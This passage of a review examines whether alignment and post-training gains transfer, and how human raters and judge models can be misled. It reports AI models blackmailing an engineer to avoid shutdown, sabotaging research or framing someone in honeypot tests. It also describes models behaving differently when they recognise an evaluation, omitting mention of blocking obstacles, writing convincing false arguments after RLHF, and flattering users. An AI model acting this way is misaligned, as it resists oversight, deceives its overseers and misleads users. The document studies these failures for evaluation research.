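A developer needs to know that a gain is real before asking whether it carries over, and this is harder when many methods are competing. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 training runs with the same software, training problems and family of models, Qwen 2.5. Li trained the models on the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and scored them on its 1,319 separate test problems. SFT used the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of answers that the models had written themselves.

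In one part of the study, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a comparison of two equally good methods will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. Over 19 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 19, or about 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 5% at most, even when the comparisons are not independent, as in Li's study, where they all used the same five DPO runs as the baseline.

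Three variants differed significantly from plain DPO before the correction but not after it. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average, while ORPO solved 53.9% (p = 0.013), DPOP 53.6% (p = 0.019) and AlphaPO 41.7% (p = 0.020). Without the correction, a paper introducing ORPO or DPOP could have reported a significant improvement of about four points. Only SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for answer length, still differed significantly after the correction, and it scored 11.5 points lower than plain DPO.

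Li concludes that changes to DPO's formula bring negligible gains. The data don't quite show that, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the variants perform equally well. By Li's figures, the ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points, and the wider interval that matches the corrected threshold runs from about −2 to +10. Li also writes that five runs per variant were enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, which is hard to believe when the same design could not confirm a four-point difference. Li used default settings for every variant, so tuning might have changed some results. A software fault could also make supposedly random runs identical. Li fixed it, repeated the main comparison at this size and got the same ranking, but 12 of the 20 variants had ended training with exactly the same loss in all five runs.

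The main comparison included a wider range of methods and tested the trained models on other tasks. MATH is a different test of mathematical ability, made up of 5,000 competition problems. The last column averages three tests of general reasoning, which cover school science, everyday situations and the meaning of pronouns. SGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers during training.

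| Method (1.5B model) | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % correct | General reasoning, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 | 59.01 |
| Best minus worst | 19.3 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

A developer who chose a method by its GSM8K score would have gained almost nothing on the other tests. Li also notes that the order of the methods changed on MATH, where SimPO rose from last on GSM8K to second. That order could easily be chance, because each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the whole gap between best and worst. A narrow gap between methods doesn't show that training had no effect, because every method might have helped equally. On the general tests they did not help, as every trained model averaged within 0.3 points of the starting model's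 59.30%. On GSM8K, even SimPO improved on the starting model's 31.2%.

Results also did not carry over from small models to larger ones. The table below compares the 1.5B model with a 7B model from the same family. In the first two columns, Li's scorer accepted an answer only in a fixed format. The last column gives the same 7B models' scores with more flexible format rules.

| Method | 1.5B, strict scoring | 7B, strict scoring | 7B, flexible scoring |
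|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO (another DPO variant) | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, the order almost reverses at 7B, and SimPO goes from worst to best. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar results, so model size is the more likely cause of the reversal. But under flexible scoring, SimPO comes fourth of five, and the gap between the best and worst methods halves. SimPO did catch up with SFT as the model grew, but its lead over the other methods came from formatting.

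The 3B model is a more extreme case. SFT raised its score from 10.7% to 18.0% under strict scoring but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under flexible scoring. A paper could therefore report the same training run as a gain or a loss, depending on which scoring method it used.

These results are more informative about how to compare training methods than about alignment. Li's models learned from maths problems, and there is no particular reason why practice at those should help with pronouns. Maths training that improves only maths has still succeeded, but honesty training is meant to change a model's conduct everywhere, so it has failed if the gain stays within one test. A developer therefore can't learn from the study how often alignment training fails in this way.

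### Training on the test and training on the reasons

Anthropic ran a more direct experiment on alignment. Its researchers had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes acted very unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three such tests, in which a model acting on its own has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They call these tests honeypots because each offers the model a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so neither could have learned about them in pretraining.

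Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then tried training on answers in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning. To get these, they gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to defer to humans on final decisions. They removed these instructions before training.

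Another dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour on the three tests |
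|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on these tests, though one was larger. Their results differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, an audit that covers a much broader range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audit measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour, using about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest test-like set.

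The low honeypot score is therefore stronger evidence of general improvement for the advice model than for the model trained on thousands of similar scenarios. With that much practice, a model would probably score low whether or not its conduct had improved elsewhere. The advice model had practised on nothing of the kind, so its low score is harder to explain unless something more general had changed. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that a developer who trains on test-like cases loses a way of detecting misalignment, while most of the misalignment may remain.

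Two models that Anthropic released showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The quality of the reasoning in the advice answers seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of a situation unlike the test. The answers went through several rounds of improvement. When the researchers left out the last round, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Kutasov and colleagues draw the general lesson that training should teach principles as well as good conduct, but they say they don't fully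 understand why some of their methods work.

They found a similar effect with training material that contained no chat examples of the desired conduct. Before chat training, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, on a model about the size of Haiku, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning and also appeared on a lighter version of the audit.

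When the researchers gave the AI in the research-sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, but kept the situation and choices the same, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often. Some of the model's good conduct had apparently become tied to the name, which suggests that its earlier training had been narrow.

The evidence for transfer comes from one company's models, and that company also wrote the constitution, the training data and the audit. An audit also covers a finite range of situations, however wide. Kutasov and colleagues likewise regard Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypot tests as a result on their current tests, not a guarantee.

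Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, gave a less encouraging general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was explaining a change in research priorities, so the remark is an informed judgement, not an experimental result. It is compatible with the earlier findings, since most of the methods Kutasov and colleagues tried first had also transferred badly. Developers should therefore demonstrate transfer for each new kind of training rather than assume it.

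### Gains between model generations

Developers more often report transfer by comparing a new model with the one before it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is an unusually detailed example. It concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Sycophancy had led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. From a sample of one million conversations, the researchers identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's first answer and 9% when they did not.

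Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways in which people pushed back, and trained its next models on them. The researchers then gave the new model real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had it continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. This makes the test harder, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole, although the new training data covered only relationships.

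The pattern could mean that the training carried over to other subjects, or that something else about Opus 4.7 made it less sycophantic generally. The two models belong to different generations, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed without a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it. This study lacks that kind of comparison, which the before-and-after studies and the experiments on Sonnet 4 include. The grader and the model that scored answers during training were also both Claude models, so the new models may have learned to give answers that a Claude grader scores highly.

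Test items chosen from an older model's failures can also exaggerate a newer model's progress. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures overlap only by chance. On a test of only the older model's recorded failures, the older model would have failed every item and the newer one would fail about 10%, even though neither is better. Running the older model again reduces this bias but may not remove it, because the items still include its particular weak points. Anthropic's test may have had this problem if some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also says that earlier models' lower scores on its fixed set of jailbreaks are expected, since the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

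### Evaluation awareness

Even a test that is far from the training data may give a false picture if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for signs that a model knows it is being tested. Its effect on a score depends on two things, how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the test items, misbehaves at rate *t* on those, and misbehaves at rate *u* on the rest. Then

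measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test (*t*) and 10% of the time when it doesn't (*u*). In ordinary use, where few situations look like tests, its rate will be close to *u*. If it recognises 20% of the test items, its measured rate is 8.2%. If the next version recognises 70% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls by more than half, to 3.7%, but users would see no change. If *t* and *u* are equal, the score is accurate however often the model recognises the test.

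Nobody can observe *a* directly, so evaluators usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Evaluators can't tell from this count whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or recognised as many and wrote about it less often.

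OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra report a few days after publication to make a similar limit clearer. The report uses "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and counts how often this happens. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. In the formula, metagaming is evidence about *a*, while oversight gaming is evidence that *t* and *u* differ, so a high rate of metagaming alone doesn't show that a score is wrong.

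The same report states that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Tasks taken from everyday work should give a model fewer hints that it is being tested than an invented story about blackmail does. The revised report also identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, so training could not have targeted them. It adds that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. With those additions, the claim of better alignment covers a range of tests, some of them well separated from training, but it is still an inference that Astra is better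 aligned in ordinary use.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had mixed alignment results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but, in two tests, more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. On most alignment tests it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the similar scores as a sign that alignment had worsened, because tests become more misleading as models recognise them more often.

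That reading is right if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. If the measured rate then stays constant while *a* rises, this implies that *u* is higher and the model behaves worse in ordinary use. With *t* at 1%, a measured rate of 5% implies a *u* of 6% if the model recognises 20% of the items, and about 14% if it recognises 70%. But more signs of awareness in a model's reasoning need not mean that it recognised more tests, and comparing the scores does not show how much its behaviour depended on recognising them. The increase in unreported obstacles is easier to interpret. If awareness makes a model behave better in tests, it would tend to hide such a problem, so it is unlikely to explain why the problem appeared more often.

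## Experiments on what human raters and judge models reward

Even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, preference judgements can mislead, because the person or judge model comparing two answers may respond to something other than their quality. A win rate shows how often a model's answers were preferred, but not why. To find out why, researchers can change one property of an answer and see whether the verdict changes, or ask people to judge answers whose correctness the researchers already know.

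### Answers with one thing changed

Besides comparing models before and after DPO, Feuer and colleagues ran experiments on the judge models. They took the answers of their highest-scoring model, the Magpie model after DPO, and made four altered versions. For one version, they changed a single fact in each answer by hand. For the other three, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every answer without changing its factual content, making it as concise as possible, making it sarcastic and irritating, or using as few different words as possible. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the judge.

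| Change to every answer | Loss of judge-model score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

The losses are shares of the original score, so a model that scored 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a false statement, and to below 2 if the answers were sarcastic. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge models' scores depend more on style than on accuracy.

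However, the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the factual error took up only one line. In one published example, a long answer explains how to build a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files, with a single line changed to recommend formatting the data inconsistently. A careful human reader might miss that line, or notice it and still find the answer useful. A fairer comparison would spread errors throughout the answer or confine the sarcasm to one sentence.

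Most people would probably have rejected the sarcastic answers too. The rewriting prompt told the model to use a "rude and jeering" tone and annoy the reader, while the judge's instructions asked for a friendly tone. No human raters judged the altered answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge model was more lenient about errors or harsher about tone than people would have been.

The 63% fall after compression is also hard to interpret, because some of it may have been justified rather than caused by length bias. The judge was told not to favour longer answers, but it was also told to look for completeness, and the rewriting removed helpful tips, code comments and list structure along with the padding.

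Even with these reservations, the small penalty for errors matters to anyone who uses such a score as evidence of alignment. Correctness was one of the judge's explicit criteria and every answer contained a new false statement, but a score of 40 would fall by only about five points. DPO raised the scores of two of Feuer and colleagues' three models by more than that, though with a different judge model. A developer could easily miss such a decline in accuracy if the same training also made the answers more attractive.

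Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers because earlier research had found that judge models treat them as a sign of quality. The score instead fell by almost half, and the judge's responses often described the citations as unnecessary. The bland rewriting lowered the score by only 8%, even though the judge had been instructed to favour a varied vocabulary. A judge model may therefore weigh some aspects of style much more heavily than others, and a developer can't assume that every superficial improvement will raise a score.

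### What the style score measures

Feuer and colleagues' other main evidence is a set of correlations. They gave four judge models definitions of five criteria and asked for a verdict on each criterion, then an overall verdict. They compared the resulting scores across the models under test.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
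| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the almost perfect correlation for style as a sign that style largely determines the overall verdict. The judge's general impression could also have influenced its style rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. The same judge model produced all six verdicts in one reply, and each part of a reply depends on what comes before it. Style was the last of the five criteria, so a judge that followed the listed order gave its style verdict just before the overall one.

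The style score looks more like a measure of general approval than a separate measure of style. Under the definition of style, judges were to mark down "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". The ranking by style matched the overall ranking exactly, so the top-scoring model must also have come first for style. Yet Feuer and colleagues describe that model's answers in general as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. The published example from it opens by calling the user's question a fantastic idea, consists largely of lists, and closes with a summary and a wish of good luck. A judge that applied the definition would hardly have ranked that model first for style.

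A factor analysis by the same researchers is consistent with this. The method identifies a few underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many ratings. In 12,000 verdicts from GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one dimension, which the researchers named "quality", though correctness also varied somewhat on its own. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because good answers tend to be good in several ways.

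The correlations are also inflated by the range of models, which ran from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Almost any two desirable qualities will rise together across such a range, and even correctness correlated at 0.881. The altered answers are better evidence that style affects verdicts, because the researchers changed the style themselves. The correlations would have been more informative if the researchers had asked for each criterion in a separate reply, without an overall verdict.

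### Length control and misleading pairs

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, and so the easiest to correct for. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval. A statistical model estimates how much the difference in length contributed to the judge's verdicts, and the published figure is the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. This makes it harder for a developer to gain on AlpacaEval just by training a model to write more. The method doesn't correct for tone or confidence, and it may discount extra length that users would have found helpful.

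Length seems to be only part of the problem. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judge models on LLMBar, a set of human-labelled answer pairs. Its adversarial part uses pairs chosen so that the worse answer looks better. There, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, even after the researchers averaged the verdicts over both orders of the answers. On an easier part of LLMBar, the median judge agreed 89% of the time.

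Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right in 79.9% of the adversarial pairs, so a preference for longer answers explains many of the judges' errors. But correcting for length would not have made the judges accurate, because they still agreed with the labels only 48.2% of the time when Mukherjee and Sitaram selected pairs in which length favoured neither answer.

The judge models often contained the information needed for a better verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The classifier matched the human labels 84.6% of the time. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it still matched the labels 68.6% of the time, compared with about 51% when they trained it on shuffled labels. A developer might therefore get more accurate verdicts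 from the same judge, but would need human labels to train the classifier. The researchers couldn't tell whether the judge used this information for its own verdict.

Few evaluations consist entirely of misleading pairs, and the 50 judges included some very small models but none of the leading companies' closed models. The average therefore exaggerates the risk for a developer who uses a strong judge on ordinary prompts. However, the proportion of misleading pairs is unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 89% of ordinary pairs and 46% of misleading ones. If one pair in ten is misleading, overall agreement is about 85%. If training makes answers look better without improving them, so that half the pairs become misleading, agreement falls to about 67%. Validating the judge only before training would not reveal this decline.

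Running the same judge again doesn't expose this kind of error either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran a small experiment in which two judge models scored answers from GPT-2. Both gave more than 90% of answers exactly the same score all three times, but their scores correlated only weakly with people's scores.

### Approval and correctness of the same answers

Human raters can make similar mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people's preference scores under-represented factual accuracy, and that an assertive tone distorted how many factual errors people perceived. If raters overlook some errors, a model trained on their preferences can gain reward because its answers improve or because the faults in them become harder to see.

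In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human approval and correctness rise together when models are trained with RLHF. They chose tasks with known answers, asked people to judge the models' outputs before and after training, and compared the approval rate with the correctness rate for each model.

One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B with two reward models. One was fitted to people's ratings of answers and arguments on this task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The readers earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

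The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

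| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. After the model was trained on the task-specific ratings, the readers' error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness can't explain the increase there.

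The raters were no less careful after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more errors after training, depending on the set-up. The programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), as one would expect with only ten raters.

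The raters' comments helped explain what had changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious faults that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to find.

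Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, so their training procedure could produce better answers. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the raters accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than after the original training. This supports their view that flaws in the reward caused the problem. The comparison is cleaner for programming than for the questions, because rewarding only the right choice did not train the model to write good arguments. Raters often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which would itself have lowered the number of wrong answers they approved.

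The programming reward is the easiest part of the design to criticise. It gave the model full reward for passing the two easiest of 34 tests, which developers don't normally do, so handling the harder cases earned nothing extra. Wen and colleagues defend the choice by showing that the reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, slightly below the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and above the correlation between true correctness and people's verdicts (0.49). The reward therefore matched these raters fairly well, but it is less clear that it resembles the rewards companies use, which may draw on more careful checks.

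It is also unclear whether the model could see the passage in the reading task. The summary of the training data lists only the question and answer options as the model's input, but Wen and colleagues describe arguments that quote fragments of the passage, and training on true correctness did improve the answers. If the passage was missing, the model had little opportunity to become more accurate, and persuasion was its main way to gain reward. The experiment would then be weaker evidence about RLHF on tasks a model is equipped to solve.

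The three-minute time limit probably also added to the raters' errors, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), which few people could read in that time. But volunteers who vote on a public website often spend less than three minutes, and nobody pays them for being right. The raters in this experiment also had to decide whether an answer was correct, while someone giving a general preference may not consider correctness at all.

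The result affects how to interpret earlier evidence for RLHF. Raters found less made-up content in InstructGPT's answers than in GPT-3's, but they could only count what they noticed. Having a source text to check against made their task easier than it would be in many other situations. The improvement may well have been real, but a check against answers established without a time limit would support it better than another round of ratings.

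### Approval of sycophantic answers

People can also approve of a response because it is sycophantic rather than good, and in personal matters there is often no answer key to reveal the difference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 models' responses with people's judgements on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. When the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

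Two experiments with 1,604 participants then examined how such answers affect people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. In both, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher and said they were about 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. After sycophantic answers, they also felt more strongly that they were in the right, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones.

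The higher ratings are a problem for preference evaluation because participants didn't recognise the flattery. They described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other model. More attentive raters would not necessarily solve this, since a reader who sees only one side of a conflict has no independent way to check the answer.

The live experiment, however, compared flattery with condemnation rather than with neutral advice. The other model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. Some participants must have received condemnation they didn't deserve and had good reason to rate it poorly. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because their critical answers matched the community's verdict.

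In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people held short conversations with three models without knowing which was which. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Asked which model they would most like to continue with, just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, where random choice would have given a third. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other models to say that their chosen model gave the most useful advice. A question about usefulness might therefore have produced a different ranking from the general choice that a win rate records.

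Ibrahim and colleagues tested for lasting effects in a separate three-week experiment. Participants who talked to the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In another study, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but part of the effect they found may have come from the critical model making people more apologetic.

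### Accuracy under pressure and user satisfaction

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested the same assistants on fixed-task benchmarks and in user studies. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions and also tested it without any. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. Two sycophantic personas were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. On TruthfulQA, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong or different one. To measure satisfaction, the researchers had 200 people each talk with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

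| Persona | MMLU-Pro, % correct | TruthfulQA under pressure, % correct | Satisfaction relative to the objective persona, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | – |
| Default (no instructions) | 54.3 | 59.6 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | +0.52 |

A developer with only the MMLU-Pro scores and the satisfaction ratings would have concluded that the strongly sycophantic persona was as knowledgeable as the objective one and more pleasant to use. Neither measure would have revealed the persona's worst fault, its tendency to abandon correct answers. MMLU-Pro could not detect this because its questions are neutral and there is no user to please. Adding a fixed-task benchmark to a preference evaluation therefore helps only if the benchmark creates the situation in which the problem occurs.

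The worst-performing persona varied even among tests of sycophancy. When a user said they liked a piece of work, the default model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic persona and 65.2% for the objective one. But the strongly sycophantic persona was the most likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The ratings do not show that people preferred wrong answers, because participants discussed questions of opinion and never saw the TruthfulQA conversations. The instructions also changed both the assistant's manner and its readiness to agree, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of the two. The objective persona fell furthest below the default on how respectful it seemed, by about 0.8 points, although its instructions asked it to be respectful. A warmer assistant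 that was just as independent might have closed much of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the lower ratings reflected worse service. Participants ended up less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the default, though the evidence for an overall difference between personas was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Lower confidence on a contested question may be a sign that the discussion was worthwhile. The share of people who changed their opinion did not differ detectably.

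In the other user study, 198 people drafted two emails, received feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. Another language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with the persona hidden. The average improvement was about 0.3 points, with no detectable difference in final quality between personas. But the 95% interval for the objective persona's advantage over the default ran from about −0.13 to +0.18, so the data are compatible with an advantage more than half as large as the average improvement. The emails were also fairly easy to write, which left little room for better feedback to improve them.

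### Evidence that sycophantic advice can help

The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. The default model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views in more than 70% of cases on each of three tests, compared with 50% for random answers. Additional agreement seems to have brought no further approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample and a different kind of task. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The group that decided alone was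 an important addition because it allows each chatbot to be compared with no advice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions about 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. This is probably because its answers still contained facts and opposing arguments that people had not considered.

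This is evidence that sycophantic advice can be better than none, but not that it improves decisions in general. Many of the tasks, such as giving money to a stranger, have no correct answer, so moving closer to people who leaned the other way is neither better nor worse. People also had less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a friend. Sycophancy still had a drawback, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised fewer opposing considerations and almost eliminated the convergence.

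Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, though by less than a tenth of a point on each scale. This does not necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, because the studies made different comparisons. People preferred a sycophantic assistant to one that condemned them, and more often than not to a neutral or challenging one, but not to an ordinary assistant that already agreed with them a good deal. Approval may therefore rise with agreement only up to about the level users are used to, but the studies' tasks and models differed too much to establish this.

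If so, preference judgements are more likely to penalise a model for being less sycophantic than its predecessor than to reward it for being more sycophantic. A developer who has reduced sycophancy could then see the win rate fall. To check whether quality has really dropped, the developer would need to test separately whether the model keeps its correct answers under pressure, and have raters judge warmth apart from the substance of the advice.

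## Correlations between preference scores and task scores across models

If the models that people prefer usually also do well on fixed tasks, a developer could replace some expensive human ratings with a cheap benchmark. Researchers have tested this by correlating win rates with benchmark scores across models, and two of their studies seem to contradict each other.

### Two results that seem to conflict

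In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) studied four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They paid about 2,100 people to compare the models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 11,300 single questions and 2,100 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings by topic to give each model 55 rating scores, then correlated these with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks.

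Most of the correlations between human ratings and benchmark scores were strongly positive. Ratings for help with language and for open questions had no clear relation to most benchmarks. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on safety prompts and on adversarial prompts about dishonesty and harm.

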